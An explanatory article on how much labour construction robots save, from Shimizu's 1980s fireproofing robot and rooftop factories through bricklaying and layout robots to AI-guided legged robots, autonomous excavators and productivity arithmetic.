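By then, Shimizu had been building robots for more than 35 years. In 1982 it set up a team to automate the spraying of fireproofing, a mixture of rock wool and cement that keeps a steel frame strong in a fire. Workers sprayed it from rolling scaffolds in thick dust, repeating the same motion along every beam. *Development of Spray Robot for Fireproof Cover Work*, by Yoshida, Ueno and colleagues at Shimizu, describes two versions of the company's machine.

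The robot was a spraying arm designed for factories, mounted on a small vehicle. The arm replayed movements that a person had taught it. The first version, SSR-1, followed a wire along the floor and stopped at metal plates. Laying the wire and plates and preparing the robot took 11.5 worker-days. SSR-2 needed no wire. It drove a set distance, then pushed a rod against the beam at two points two metres apart to find its position. If the rod went 20 millimetres further at one point than at the other, the robot was about 0.6 degrees out of line and turned to correct this. Preparation fell to about two worker-days.

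The team tried SSR-2 on two floors of a 40-storey building with a standard floor plan. The robot sprayed a section of beam in 22 minutes, compared with 51 minutes for a worker. Over 100 sections, that advantage disappeared:

| Hours for 100 sections | Worker | SSR-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spraying | 86 | 36 |
| Finishing by hand | 26 | 26 |
| Teaching the robot | – | 36 |
| Transporting the robot | – | 15 |
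| Total | 112 | 113 |

The robot would have saved a larger share of the time on a longer run. If teaching and transport still took 51 hours in total, 500 sections would take the robot 361 hours and a worker 560, a saving of 36 per cent. But people still had to smooth the coating by hand, so the saving could not exceed 45 per cent on a run of any length. The robot's hours also leave out the time of anyone who had to watch it.

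*Japan's Skyscraper Factories* (Potter, 2021) reports that Japanese contractors had developed more than 100 kinds of single-task robot by the 1990s. Many worked quickly but took a long time to set up and couldn't reach into narrow spaces. Safety rules kept other workers at a distance, so a robot could delay the trades around it. When a robot did finish early, the project often still had to wait for the next job to start.

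### Factories on top of skyscrapers

From the mid-1980s, the contractors tried changing the site to suit the robots. With Shimizu's SMART system, a crew assembled the top of the building on the ground, hung cranes from it, wrapped it in protective sheeting and jacked it up on four towers. Computer-controlled hoists carried columns, beams and floor slabs into place under this platform, and robots welded the steel. When a floor was complete, the jacks raised the 1,200-ton platform by one storey in an hour and a half.

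*Development and Application of the SMART System* (Maeda, 1994) describes Shimizu's first use of the full system, on a 20-storey bank building in Nagoya. Labour fell by about half on the work the system covered and by an estimated 30 per cent on the whole project. As the crew gained practice and the engineers improved the software, the time per floor fell from nine days to five.

A 30 per cent saving is far more than any single robot has achieved on a whole building, but robots account for only part of it. Shimizu also used precast floor slabs, preassembled pipes, and wall panels with windows and air-conditioning equipment already fitted. Maeda counts only on-site labour, so the saving includes some work that had moved to factories.

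Obayashi's Big Canopy is a fairer test of the machinery. Potter reports that putting up a floor with it took only a quarter of the labour needed with a more traditional precast system. Both methods used factory-made concrete parts, so moving work to factories explains less of the difference. However, putting up floors is only part of a building job, and Obayashi designed the parts to suit its system. *Present Circumstances of an Automated Construction System for High-Rise Reinforced Concrete Buildings* (Furuya, Shiokawa and colleagues, 2000) lists just four projects in five years.

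These systems were expensive, and each could build only one building at a time. Setup usually took a month and sometimes three, and one contractor found that its system saved no time on an eight-storey building. Another, Kajima, calculated that its system would pay for itself after about eight buildings, which would take at least 20 years. *Integrated Automated/Robotic On-site Factories*, a survey of the field, counted 30 systems and about 60 uses, an average of about two each. In 2021, Potter found no sign that anyone was still using them.

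The costs were harder to reduce because engineers often had to wait months or years to test an improvement on the next building.

### How a machine lays bricks

Bricklaying looks like an ideal job for a robot because a wall contains thousands of nearly identical bricks at regular intervals, and lifting them wears out masons' bodies. Inventors were patenting bricklaying machines by 1899 (Potter, 2021, *Where are the robotic bricklayers*).

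Mortar is a large part of the difficulty. It is something between a liquid and a solid, its flow depends on how it is handled, and each batch differs slightly. Bricks can also settle unevenly on it. Masons therefore keep checking the wall against a string or a level and tapping bricks into line. Nailing does not require this judgement, because a nail holds well enough even when it goes in slightly crooked.

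The two best-known machines are SAM100, made by the American company Construction Robotics, and Hadrian X, made by the Australian company FBR. SAM100 lays ordinary bricks from a scaffold that rises with the wall. Its arm picks up a brick, coats it with mortar from a dispenser and places it according to a digital map of the wall, while sensors correct for the movement of the platform. Hadrian X carries large blocks along a boom on the back of a truck and sets them in place with adhesive instead of mortar. Wind and vibration shake the boom, so the head at its end adjusts its position hundreds of times a second, according to Autodesk's *This bricklaying robot is changing the future of construction*.

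| Part of the job | SAM100 | Hadrian X |
|---|---|---|
| Laying straight walls | Robot | Robot |
| Corners | Masons | Robot |
| Joints | Masons remove the excess mortar and shape the joints | Render covers the wall |
| Wall ties or steel reinforcement | Masons | Workers |
| Materials | Ordinary bricks | Special blocks |

### What SAM saved

SAM lays bricks faster than a mason, but it does not necessarily save labour in the same proportion. According to NSPE (2014), the magazine of an American engineers' society, its maker was promising 1,500 to 2,000 bricks a day in 2014, compared with a mason's 400 to 500. The Mason Contractors Association of America's *Lay it again, SAM* (2015) reports a similar rate of about 230 an hour, but the maker expected this to cut masonry firms' costs by only 30 per cent.

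On one university building, the saving was much smaller than the robot's speed suggests. SAM laid 200 to 250 bricks an hour, according to Builder's *Robot Brick Layer Slashes Construction Time*, while a mason averaged 250 a day. SAM was therefore six to eight times as fast as a mason, but the brickwork went only about twice as fast, taking two to three months instead of four to five.

SAM also needed a crew of five. Five masons laying 250 bricks each would finish 1,250 a day, while SAM would lay 1,600 to 2,000 if it ran for eight hours without stopping. On those figures, output per worker would rise by 28 to 60 per cent.

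On a larger job, a $52 million naval barracks in Illinois, SAM could lay a brick every seven to ten seconds, Building Design+Construction reports. Twenty masons still worked on quality and joints, according to Fortune (2019). A member of the project team told Building Design+Construction that SAM was not "a large cost reducer", though it might shorten the schedule.

SAM could also cause new delays. Potter recounts that on one site, the robot's platform was much heavier than the firm's usual scaffolding. The wall behind it didn't have enough bracing, so SAM had to stop and the whole project slowed down. On another site, the masons changed the brick size and someone had to remake the digital map.

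The company has had more success with the MULE, a simpler lifting arm that supports blocks of up to 135 pounds while a mason guides them into position. The bricklayers' union welcomed the MULE but worried that SAM would replace its members. By 2026 Construction Robotics was promoting the MULE as a machine that works alongside people.

### Hadrian X and Monumental

Hadrian X removes more of the mason's work but costs much more. It averaged 174 blocks an hour on its first commercial building, a community centre in Western Australia in 2020, according to The Market Online. *He sold his last company to Palantir* (Lazarus, 2026) puts its top rate at 360 blocks an hour and its price at nearly $6 million.

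At that price, a machine that lasts ten years costs about $600,000 a year before interest, repairs and operators. If a mason costs $100,000 a year, Hadrian has to replace at least six of them. At its top rate it would lay 2,880 blocks in eight hours, about as many as seven masons would lay at 400 each. It would therefore have to run near top speed almost every working day to pay for itself, although the comparison would improve if its blocks were larger than the masons' blocks.

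Few buyers have taken that risk. FBR signed a non-binding agreement to sell one machine to a builder in New South Wales for A$7.8 million, according to Inspenet's *FBR moves forward in construction automation*. Quartr's *FBR (FBR) H2 2025 earnings summary* shows that in early 2026 the company was still losing money and waiting for more Hadrian sales.

Monumental, a Dutch company, has got further by selling brickwork instead of robots. Its small self-driving machines use whatever bricks and mortar the contractor has already specified, and it charges by the brick or the square metre, as a bricklaying subcontractor would. Lazarus reports that by July 2026 Monumental had more than 150 robots on European building sites and was preparing to enter the United States. This is strong evidence that contractors will buy robotic brickwork on the right terms, but the number of robots doesn't show how much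 labour they save without a count of the people working beside them.

All these machines need a supply of bricks close at hand, and carrying the bricks there also takes work. In *Towards Autonomous Bricklaying Using Boston Dynamics Spot* (Sorensen, vom Hofe and Fitzek, 2026), a four-legged robot fetched wooden blocks from a pile four metres away and stacked them without mortar. It built the same 14-block wall ten times without a collapse, taking about 50 seconds a block and spending 63 per cent of that time walking.

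### Layout, drilling, drywall and reinforcing bars

Marking the positions of walls on a bare floor suits a robot better than laying bricks, because the robot only has to find its position and draw. BuildOps, which sells software to contractors, describes a job that would have taken two workers 348 hours each but took one worker with an HP SitePrint robot 44 hours. Labour fell by 94 per cent, but rental and usage fees offset a third of the savings on wages, so the total cost fell by 61 per cent.

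Independent comparisons are scarcer. *A construction robot evaluation framework*, a Stanford University thesis, proposes a standard method for them, because contractors were taking up to ten months to assess a promising robot. Graduate students then used the method to compare ten robots with ordinary methods on 12 building projects in several countries. Four of their results appear here with the layout job:

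| Robot | Job | Labour or time on the task | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP SitePrint | Marking wall positions | 696 to 44 worker-hours | –61% |
| Hilti Jaibot | Drilling ceilings in a health centre in Phoenix | 1,840 to 437 worker-hours | +6% |
| Canvas | Finishing drywall in offices and laboratories | Half the time with a similar crew | –8% |
| TyBot | Tying reinforcing bars on a bridge in Louisiana | Six workers to two | –29% |
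| Liftbot | Lifting scaffolding parts up a tower | Ten workers to four | –33% |

The robot companies and the contractors supplied the data, and the students filled some gaps with assumptions, so the figures are estimates for promising jobs, not industry averages. The ten robots cut the cost of their tasks by 13 per cent on average, but four of them raised it. Nearly all ten still needed an operator nearby.

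The drilling robot came close to simply replacing wages with lease payments. It removed three quarters of the labour, but it rented for $15,000 a month and the workers it replaced earned only $30 an hour. The calculation also assumed that workers would otherwise drill every hole. Setting metal inserts in the concrete before it hardens, a cheap change that the contractor often makes, would leave only about 5 per cent of the holes to drill.

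Canvas, whose robot sprays on drywall compound and sands it smooth, also saved time largely by changing the process. A new way of applying the compound cut the drying time, a delay builders had tolerated for decades, but it wasted 50% more material than the usual method.

### Faster tasks and faster projects

A robot shortens a project only if other work is waiting for it. Bricks & Bytes' *Why Most Robotics Pilots Die on the Jobsite*, which summarises a report by three venture investors, says that robots can cut the time needed to tie a large mat of reinforcing bars from 12 days to between four and six. But TyBot has to stay about a shift behind the crew laying the bars. On the Louisiana bridge, the contractor allowed a week for each span, so the robot would have worked only one or two days a week, and tying the bars faster would just have left it idle for longer.

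Automating layout is more likely to speed up the project, because several trades can't start until they know where the walls and pipes will go. The investors estimate that it saves seven to ten days on a large commercial building. This saving depends on a finished and agreed digital model, since a robot working from an outdated one will mark the wrong positions.

In *Can robots solve the housing crisis?* (Branson, 2026), the British surveyor Séamus Carroll says that automation on site might save weeks, while faster approvals could save years. His comparison is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it concerns how long projects take, not how much labour they use.

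### Do regular sites favour robots?

Solar farms are a good place to test how much labour single-task robots save, because they have thousands of identical panels and piles, usually on open ground. If irregular work were the main thing holding robots back, robots should do best on solar farms.

Single-task robots are used on solar farms, but the measured gains are moderate. Bricks & Bytes reports that self-driving kits on existing pile-driving rigs raise the installation rate by 25 to 40 per cent over manual operation. If the crew stays the same size, that means 20 to 29 per cent less labour per pile. Layout robots have saved much more labour inside ordinary buildings.

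The likely reason is that a rig already did the heavy work. The kit only helps position and control the rig, whereas a layout robot takes over measuring that people did with tape measures. Robots are easier to use on regular work, but the labour they save depends on how much of the work people were still doing by hand.

Panel installation should therefore offer more scope to save labour, since crews have traditionally carried and fastened panels by hand. Construction Briefing's *What useful jobs can robots perform on sites* shows a robot from the American contractor Rosendin that takes panels from self-driving carriers, but gives no figures for labour. The article also reports McKinsey's view that AI-powered robots are good at picking up and placing heavy objects but poor at handling cables. If so, a robot could set the panels in place, but people would still connect them.

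Surveying provides clearer evidence that repetition matters. Civ Robotics, an Israeli company that began with machines for marking out solar farms, offered a wheeled version for a swimming complex in Copenhagen. The robot was estimated to take 5.5 hours to mark 600 points, compared with 57 hours for the usual method, which takes two workers. But the project needed only 267 points. Training and the monthly fee cost the same however few points the robot marks, so a smaller job saves proportionally less.

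Brick paving supports the same conclusion. Potter notes that several companies sell machines for laying brick roads, even though machines for building brick walls have had limited success for over a century. A road is flat and continuous, with far fewer corners and openings than a wall.

### How many contractors use robots?

BuiltWorlds (2026), a network for construction companies and their technology suppliers, surveyed general and specialty contractors and found that 79 per cent used robots on site to some degree, up from 29 per cent in 2025. The share of all firms surveyed that had only tried a robot, on one or more sites, rose from 12 to 32 per cent.

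That jump is too large to accept at face value. Construction Dive (2025) reported that, in BuiltWorlds' previous survey, 46 per cent of firms were actively using robots, down from 65 per cent in 2024. BuiltWorlds' summary of its *2026 Annual Equipment & Robotics Benchmarking Report* (2026) gives the latest increase as nearly 45 per cent, which doesn't fit a rise from 29 to 79. Changes in the sample or definitions probably explain much of the movement. BuiltWorlds' announcement gives no sample size, and contractors who answer a technology network's survey are likely to be keener on robots than most.

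In BuiltWorlds' *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026), no firm described robots as a standard part of its operations. Sixteen per cent used them regularly across projects and 19 per cent selectively. Layout was the most common use, at 45 per cent, followed by scanning and recording finished work, at 35 per cent. No other use exceeded 6 per cent.

The most common robots on building sites measure and mark, and very few put anything in place. Boston Dynamics, whose four-legged robot contractors use mainly for scanning, was the most widely adopted supplier. Contractors' reasons for using robots fit this pattern. In the same report, 39 per cent said they used them to improve accuracy and 32 per cent to reduce manual effort, but only 16 per cent to cut costs. Accuracy can save labour later by preventing mistakes, though a count of users doesn't measure how much.

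### Why contractors don't repeat pilots

Many contractors try a robot once and send it back. The investors' report calls some of these trials "innovation tourism", because the firm wants to have tried a robot but has no plan to use it again even if it works. Bricks & Bytes lists four common failures:

- Nobody at the contractor is responsible for the robot, so small problems build up until it stands unused.
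- The firm picks a chaotic site for the first trial.
- One project pays for the trial, while any benefit goes to the company's later projects.
- Managers ignore the crew's suggestions, so the supplier never learns what to fix.

The investors conclude that the technology is rarely at fault. They have an interest in that conclusion, and one of them, Hilti Ventures, belongs to the company that makes the ceiling-drilling robot. In Phoenix, that robot would have raised the cost of the job even with good management, and poor management doesn't explain SAM's trouble with corners and joints.

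The investors are more convincing on who should own a robot. A general contractor may not have another suitable bridge deck for a year, but a firm that specialises in reinforcing bars ties them on every job. Such firms have adopted tying robots fastest. Subcontracting may weaken the incentive to improve a project as a whole, but it gives these firms enough of the same task to keep a robot busy.

Suppliers are also starting to charge by the pile, the scan or the square metre, as Monumental does for its walls. A contractor can then compare the robot's price with an ordinary subcontractor's quote, and pays nothing for days when the robot is idle. The supplier bears the cost of those days and has to find enough other sites to fill them.

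## Can newer robots cope with a site that keeps changing?

By late 2026, newer robots could walk around a changing site, record its progress and dig rough earthworks with nobody in the cab. There is much less evidence that a general-purpose robot can fit parts together on such a site, a task that accounts for much of the labour on a building.

For years, the most successful construction robots were small machines that did repetitive jobs, according to *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026). A robot that copes with variation could do work too irregular for those machines.

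### How newer robots find their way and choose movements

Shimizu's fireproofing robot of the 1980s had to feel for a beam to find its position. Newer robots build a map as they move. A lidar scanner times pulses of laser light to measure the distance to nearby surfaces, and software lines up each scan with earlier ones. The shift needed to line them up shows how far the robot has moved, and the software adds newly visible surfaces to the map. Engineers call this simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. Each match is slightly wrong, so errors build up until the robot recognises a place it has already scanned.

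The map contains surfaces but no room names, so some systems compare it with the building's drawings. The software rotates the drawn walls until they roughly fit the scanned ones. It then repeatedly pairs points on the drawn walls with the nearest scanned points and moves the drawing to shrink the gaps. The robot can then find "office 12" on its map.

Learned models can help robots deal with things the drawings don't show. A neural network trained on images and captions can find a toolbox without anyone programming its shape. Other networks choose movements, and often learn to do so by imitation. Engineers record what skilled operators see and do, then train the network to predict the next movement. Construction Digital's *Hitachi's Physical AI Project Focusing on Excavators* describes one such system, which learns from operators' lever movements, camera footage and work instructions. ENR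 reports that Bedrock Robotics, an American company that automates excavators, uses several experienced operators as teachers because each digs differently.

Many robot foundation models, the large networks meant to control robots across many tasks, are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. In November 2026, Doosan Bobcat and the Korean company MAUM.AI demonstrated a driverless loader that used such a model, according to The Construction Index's *Bobcat trials autonomous skid-steer loader* (2026). The loader cleared turkey manure, which is messy and varied work, but mistakes are easy to fix because the machine can go back for anything it misses.

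### From fetching a block to placing it

Building a wall is less forgiving. Suppose a site manager asks a robot to fetch a block from a pallet downstairs and set it in a half-built partition:

| Step | What the robot has to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | Turn the words into a room and an object | It chooses the wrong room or ignores a condition, such as "not the chipped ones" |
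| Find its position | Match its scan to the map and drawing | It mistakes a stack of plasterboard for a wall |
| Plan a route | Avoid obstacles and closed areas | The schedule is out of date, or a crew has blocked the only corridor |
| Find the block | Estimate its position and angle from camera images | Dust, glare or a similar object misleads the software |
| Pick it up | Grip it firmly and squarely | The block slips or sits crooked in the gripper |
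| Carry it | Keep its balance and avoid people | The load shifts on the stairs |
| Place it | Line it up with the wall and lower it | A small error in the robot's heading moves the block out of line |
| Check it | Measure the result and correct it | The robot accepts a bad block, and the next one rests on it |

The robot needs to be much more accurate in its last few steps than in its first few. A one-degree error in its heading moves the end of a one-metre arm about 17 millimetres sideways, more than the thickness of a typical mortar joint, so it has to measure again close to the work. One tunnel-surveying robot does this with a camera at the tip of its arm, which helps it set a prism directly above a reference point, as decn.co.jp (2026) reported in June.

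Three recent experiments each tested part of this sequence.

### Unplanned requests in an office building

In *Task-Aware Positioning for Improvisational Tasks in Mobile Construction Robots* (March 2026), Jang, Baek and Lee tested whether a robot could carry out requests it had not been programmed for. They used a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in an office building that stood in for a construction site. A typical request was to inspect the fire extinguisher that had no yellow tag.

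The robot had a floor plan and a map of the walls, but not the locations of the objects. It walked to the right area, then sent camera images to GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model released in 2024. The model chose small movements, such as 25 centimetres forward or 15 degrees to the left, until the robot was facing the object from less than a metre away. The robot also had to detect that it had finished.

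| Test | Tasks completed | Sessions completed without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 33 of 35 | 13 of 15 |
| Find it beside a similar object | 31 of 35 | 11 of 15 |
| Respond to changed instructions on the way | 31 of 33 | 13 of 15 |
| Total | 95 of 103 (92.2%) | 37 of 45 (82.2%) |

People gave the instructions but didn't steer the robot. Only one of the eight failures came from choosing the wrong area. In the others, the robot stopped too far away (three times), approached the wrong object (twice), never found its target, or reached it but didn't detect that it had. The language model also followed conditions much better than ordinary object-recognition software. In a separate comparison of 15 requests, it picked the right object 13 times, while two widely used recognition models did so four and five times.

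The robot was slow, taking 124 seconds on an average task to cover 13.7 metres, which a person walks in about ten seconds. Much of the delay came from waiting for GPT-4o's answers, so faster and more capable models should help. It is harder to know how well the method would work on a real site, with moving crews and far more clutter. The robot also only had to reach the place where work would begin, without handling anything.

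### Rooms and closed areas on a construction site

*CORNAV* (Ali Pour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents navigation software of the same name. The software combines a robot's map with the building's drawings and the contractor's schedule, so that the robot can avoid a room on the day a crew pours concrete there. The researchers ran it on images, distances and positions that a Go2 robot had recorded on three floors of an active construction site and in an office.

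Without drawings, the software could hardly tell one room from another. A recognition system that named rooms by their appearance matched the drawings for only one of 30 areas, and for none on the construction floors, where an unfinished kitchen, for example, doesn't look much like a finished one. With the drawings, CORNAV succeeded on 39 of 54 requests (72.2 per cent), compared with seven (13.0 per cent) without them.

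That success rate measures how often the software found the right target, not how often a robot reached it. CORNAV found a permitted route for only 25 of the 54 requests. It located all 13 permanent fixtures, such as toilets, because they were in the drawings, but only 26 of the 41 movable objects.

The schedule made the planned routes much safer. All of them avoided the closed areas when the software used it, compared with 53.7 per cent without it. A language model also read the hazard notes and used them to close areas that someone had wrongly marked as needing only caution. It judged all eight test cases correctly, but that is too few to establish how often it would miss a hazard. The notes in those cases also described the hazards accurately. If a crew moves a concrete pour and nobody updates the schedule, the software won't treat the new pour area as closed.

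The researchers also ran 12 live tests, shared between the Go2 and a Unitree G1 humanoid. In every test, the robot reached its destination or correctly stayed where it was because the schedule ruled out a route. These tests show that the software works on both machines, but they don't give a success rate for the humanoid.

CORNAV matched the drawing to the map with an error of 28 to 39 centimetres on the construction floors. That is accurate enough to identify a room, but a robot that placed parts by this map alone would miss the frame, because the error is seven to ten times the thickness of a timber stud.

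### Placing blocks with a four-legged robot

Sorensen and colleagues avoided this problem in their bricklaying experiment with Boston Dynamics' Spot by putting a printed marker in each work area. Spot measured its position from the marker before picking up or placing each block. A digital model specified where each block belonged in the finished wall. People had also recorded the walking routes and stacked the blocks in known positions, so the robot didn't have to search for anything.

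Nobody had to intervene during Spot's ten indoor runs. The robot needed 50 seconds for each block, including about 19 to pick it up and place it. At that pace it would lay about 570 blocks in eight hours, slightly more than a mason's daily output of bricks. But a mason works with mortar, and Spot's wooden blocks weighed 550 grams, about a quarter as much as clay bricks of that size. The researchers chose wood to avoid damaging the robot.

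Spot placed blocks less accurately as the wall got higher. In the first layer, which stood on a non-slip mat, the median error was about a millimetre in each direction. Higher up, the smooth blocks slid more easily and the gripper was further from the marker on the ground. The average error was still below 10 millimetres, but the root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large misses, was 28 millimetres. An older tracked robot kept its worst error to 7 millimetres over 1,600 bricks, but it weighed 1.4 tonnes and, unlike Spot, could not climb stairs.

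Spot climbed stairs between the blocks and the wall in an outdoor test. It repeatedly stacked a straight wall, although the team did not measure its accuracy there.

### Digging with nobody in the cab

Among real construction tasks, robots have advanced furthest in digging. Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026) points out that each bucketful changes the ground the machine has to dig next. A fixed path would therefore soon be useless. But rough digging tolerates error, much as harvesting grain does. If the bucket comes up half full, the next pass can collect the rest.

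Bedrock's excavators were still working under supervision in November 2025. By then they had moved more than 65,000 cubic yards of earth at a factory site in Phoenix, loading human-driven trucks (Oitzman, 2025, *Bedrock Robotics announces autonomous excavation milestone*). Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test* reports that Bedrock has fitted excavators of 20 to 80 tons with equipment that includes lidar, GPS, motion sensors and eight cameras.

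In August 2026, Bedrock Robotics began running excavators without operators in the cab on projects in Nevada and Texas. The company says it has been doing this as paid work since mid-August. The machines clear ground, cut and fill, and make rough cuts ahead of more detailed work, the company's chief technology officer told Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*. A site manager sets the plan, and the excavator chooses its own movements. Construction Dive reports that it stops if a person gets too close and calls for human help if it gets stuck.

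Paid digging on active sites is the strongest evidence so far that learned control can cope with changing ground, but the evidence is early and nearly all of it comes from the company, Bedrock. The August reports by Oitzman and Construction Dive give the size of the projects, including one of 1.2 million cubic yards, but not how much the machines had dug without an operator, how often they needed help or how their pace compared with a person's. Bedrock describes its system as a kit that can be installed on existing excavators in a day, yet in August it was deploying only new machines that it had fitted and tested at its headquarters.

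Gravis Robotics, a Swiss company, developed an autonomous excavator with the manufacturer Develon. The excavator first worked on a live construction site in June 2026, according to MHW Magazine's *Real-X excavator marks major step towards autonomous construction*. Hub-4's *Develon reaches new milestone in Autonomous Earthmoving* identifies the user as KIBAG, a Swiss construction and building materials company. Two months later SoftBank, which had also backed Katerra, invested $200 million in Gravis. The investment shows confidence in the technology but is little evidence of how well the excavator digs.

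Compacting soil is even more regular work. Raczon (2026) reports in *Autonomous Equipment Creeps Even Closer to Conventional Jobsites* that one operator was supervising three autonomous rollers on a new runway in Puerto Rico in September 2026. If each roller would otherwise have its own driver, this cuts the labour for rolling by two thirds. The number of machines per supervisor matters just as much for excavators, because moving the operator from the cab to an office saves no labour if each machine still needs its own supervisor.

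### Inspection robots and humanoids

The new robots used inside buildings mostly carry cameras. Stanton (2026), in *McLaren Construction deploys autonomous robots on its sites*, reports that McLaren, a British contractor, had tested Spot on several sites by July 2026, including the refurbishment of a London university building. Software from the American company FieldAI guides the robot while it captures images and three-dimensional scans. McLaren plans to use these to check progress, safety and whether the work matches the digital model. Thibault (2026), in *Caterpillar partners with FieldAI for equipment automation*, reports that Caterpillar also agreed in September to work with FieldAI on autonomous machines.

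Shimizu began field trials of a humanoid in July 2026 at the site of what will be Japan's tallest building. *Japanese contractor Shimizu carries out full-scale field trials of AI robots* (Southeast Asia Construction, 2026) reports that the robot walked a preset route at one metre per second with a camera in its hand. The company is also testing a robot arm that learns to paint by imitating workers. A Shimizu manager quoted in Quirke's *Japan's Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site* (2026) called robots that make their own decisions on site "a completely new phenomenon". In this trial, however, people chose the humanoid's route in advance, and carrying a camera takes very little manual skill.

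Other Japanese trials that autumn were similar. On 8 September, a four-legged robot walked by itself over obstacles and small steps on suspended scaffolding, according to the contractor Oriental Shiraishi (2026). On 24 September, a Unitree R1 humanoid carried a 360-degree camera around a building site and sent live video to people elsewhere, according to Nossa (2026), the company that supplied the video system. Walking on scaffolding is an advance over wheeled machines that need a swept floor, but both robots were there only to observe.

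| Machine | Date | What it did | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock excavators, Nevada and Texas | Since August 2026 | Rough digging to a manager's plan | Paid work |
| Gravis and Develon excavator, Switzerland | June 2026 | Earthmoving | First use on a live site |
| Three rollers, Puerto Rico | September 2026 | Compacting a runway under one supervisor | Work on a live project |
| Spot, McLaren | July 2026 | Capturing images and scans | Tested on several sites, wider use planned |
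| Humanoid, Shimizu | July 2026 | Walking a preset route with a camera | Trial |
| Four-legged robot, Oriental Shiraishi | September 2026 | Walking on suspended scaffolding | Trial |

Some contractors are moving beyond trials. In late November 2026, Kajima began deploying autonomous mobile robots at full scale across its construction sites, according to *Kajima rolls out autonomous mobile robots powered by physical AI* (Hải Ninh, 2026).

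### Could general-purpose robots do without repetition?

Supporters of general-purpose robots argue that a machine which has already learned a skill can use it on a short or unusual job. Shimizu's old fireproofing robot saved no time over a worker on 100 sections of beam because of the hours spent teaching it. Without those hours, it would have taken 31 per cent less time than the worker.

A robot that can do several jobs would also spend less time idle than one that only ties reinforcing bars. *Shimizu Corp. to Full-Scale Implementation of Physical AI* (decn.co.jp, 2026) reports that Shimizu expects its AI robots to become this versatile. *Kawada Technologies advances development of humanoid robots to address labor shortages* (Báo Xây dựng, December 2025) reports that Kawada, another Japanese company, is testing a humanoid for jobs too small to justify a dedicated machine, such as sorting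 and carrying reusable parts for building bridges.

Supporting tasks such as preparing, carrying and monitoring don't require a carpenter's manual skill, and they took 47.8 per cent of productive time on site in a study cited by Jang and colleagues. Language models could also help managers reassign robots when plans change, for example by moving them indoors when it rains. In *Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (June 2025), Deng, Fu and colleagues found that the best models converted plain-language updates into scheduling rules with more than 97 per cent accuracy. They tested this in simulation and kept people in charge of interpreting progress and handling disruptions.

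The evidence that newer robots can cope is weakest for skilled handwork. Spot's blocks had no mortar, and the humanoids on Japanese sites only carried cameras. Deng and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which robots screwed plasterboard to a ceiling, one of the more repetitive jobs in a building. The robots succeeded about 78 per cent of the time in initial tests. An excavator can retry a missed scoop, but a screw driven through a hidden pipe causes damage that someone has to repair.

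Reliability also becomes harder to achieve as jobs get longer. A robot that completes each step 92 per cent of the time, about the rate in Jang and colleagues' tests, would get through 20 steps in a row only about one time in five. To finish 99 per cent of such jobs, it could fail on only about one step in 2,000. These figures assume that the robot never recovers from a mistake. One that noticed a crooked block and reset it would do much better, so teaching robots to check their work could matter as much as making them better at each step.

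Working near people creates a different problem. Bedrock's excavators can stop when someone approaches without losing much time, because people don't need to stand beside a bucket for most of the day. Indoors, several trades may share one corridor. On two of the three construction floors in the CORNAV tests, the robot had no way around any area needing caution that lay on its route. A robot that stopped for everyone who passed would get little done there, but it would need very dependable sensing to keep moving. Humanoids also need power to balance, so an emergency switch that cuts the power could make one fall on somebody.

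The last constraint is data, because learned control still depends on repetition, although the examples can come from many sites. Bedrock trained its system on tens of thousands of hours in the field, and an excavator makes much the same movements wherever it digs. A robot that could hang drywall, join pipes and wire sockets would need examples of all three. Foundation models might reduce the number needed by carrying over skills from other kinds of work, but Shimizu still expects to need a continuous cycle of collecting site data, simulation, training and field tests. A large contractor can run such a cycle on its own projects, but the many American builders with fewer than five employees would have to wait for a supplier to do it.

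Contractors could also make sites easier for robots. JTC, a Singapore government agency that develops industrial property, is working with the Japanese contractor Obayashi to define a "robot-ready" site. Construction Equipment's *How Close Is Construction to Fully Autonomous Jobsites?* (2026) predicts gradual automation that depends on people and trusted data, rather than unstaffed sites. Simple measures such as printed markers, up-to-date schedules and clear routes would help today's robots, though someone on site would have to keep these measures in place.

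## How much of the gap could robots close?

If robots took over all the direct work on American building sites, builders would produce roughly twice as much per hour. That would close about a third of the productivity gap that has opened between construction and manufacturing since 1950, counting every doubling equally. Closing the whole gap would require removing nearly nine tenths of the hours worked. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because they assume that robots can remove a given share of the hours.

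### From hours saved to output per hour

Suppose a task takes 10 of every 100 hours on a building, and a robot doubles its speed. The building now takes 95 hours, so output per hour rises by about 5 per cent. Even an infinitely fast robot would raise it by only 11 per cent, because the other 90 hours would remain. In general:

*new output per hour ÷ old output per hour = 1 ÷ (1 – share of hours removed)*

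Saving an hour of labour raises productivity more when fewer hours remain. Cutting a job from 100 hours to 90 raises output per hour by 11 per cent, while cutting it from 20 to 10 doubles output per hour. As robots speed up the work they can do, the work they can't do soon takes up most of the remaining hours. If they do half the work ten times as fast and the other half doesn't change, output per hour rises by 82 per cent, and the unchanged half then takes up 91 per cent of the hours.

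Researchers who study how building workers spend their time distinguish direct work, which adds something to the building, from supporting work, such as carrying materials and setting up tools. Jang and colleagues put direct work at 52.2 per cent of productive time and supporting work at 47.8 per cent. They credit the figures to *Activity Analysis for Direct-Work Rate Improvement in Construction* (Gouett, Haas and colleagues, 2011), which used six case studies and 26 project data points from two large firms. Gouett and colleagues aimed to help managers raise the share of direct work, not to estimate an industry average.

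The table applies that split, and assumes that the robots create no new work for people:

| Scenario | Hours removed | Output per hour | Share of a ninefold gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the speed of a task that takes 10% of hours | 5% | × 1.05 | 2% |
| Automate half the direct work | 26% | × 1.35 | 14% |
| Raise productivity by 2% a year for 25 years | 39% | × 1.64 | 23% |
| Automate all the supporting work | 47.8% | × 1.9 | 30% |
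| Automate all the direct work | 52.2% | × 2.1 | 34% |
| Match manufacturing's ninefold rise | 89% | × 9 | 100% |

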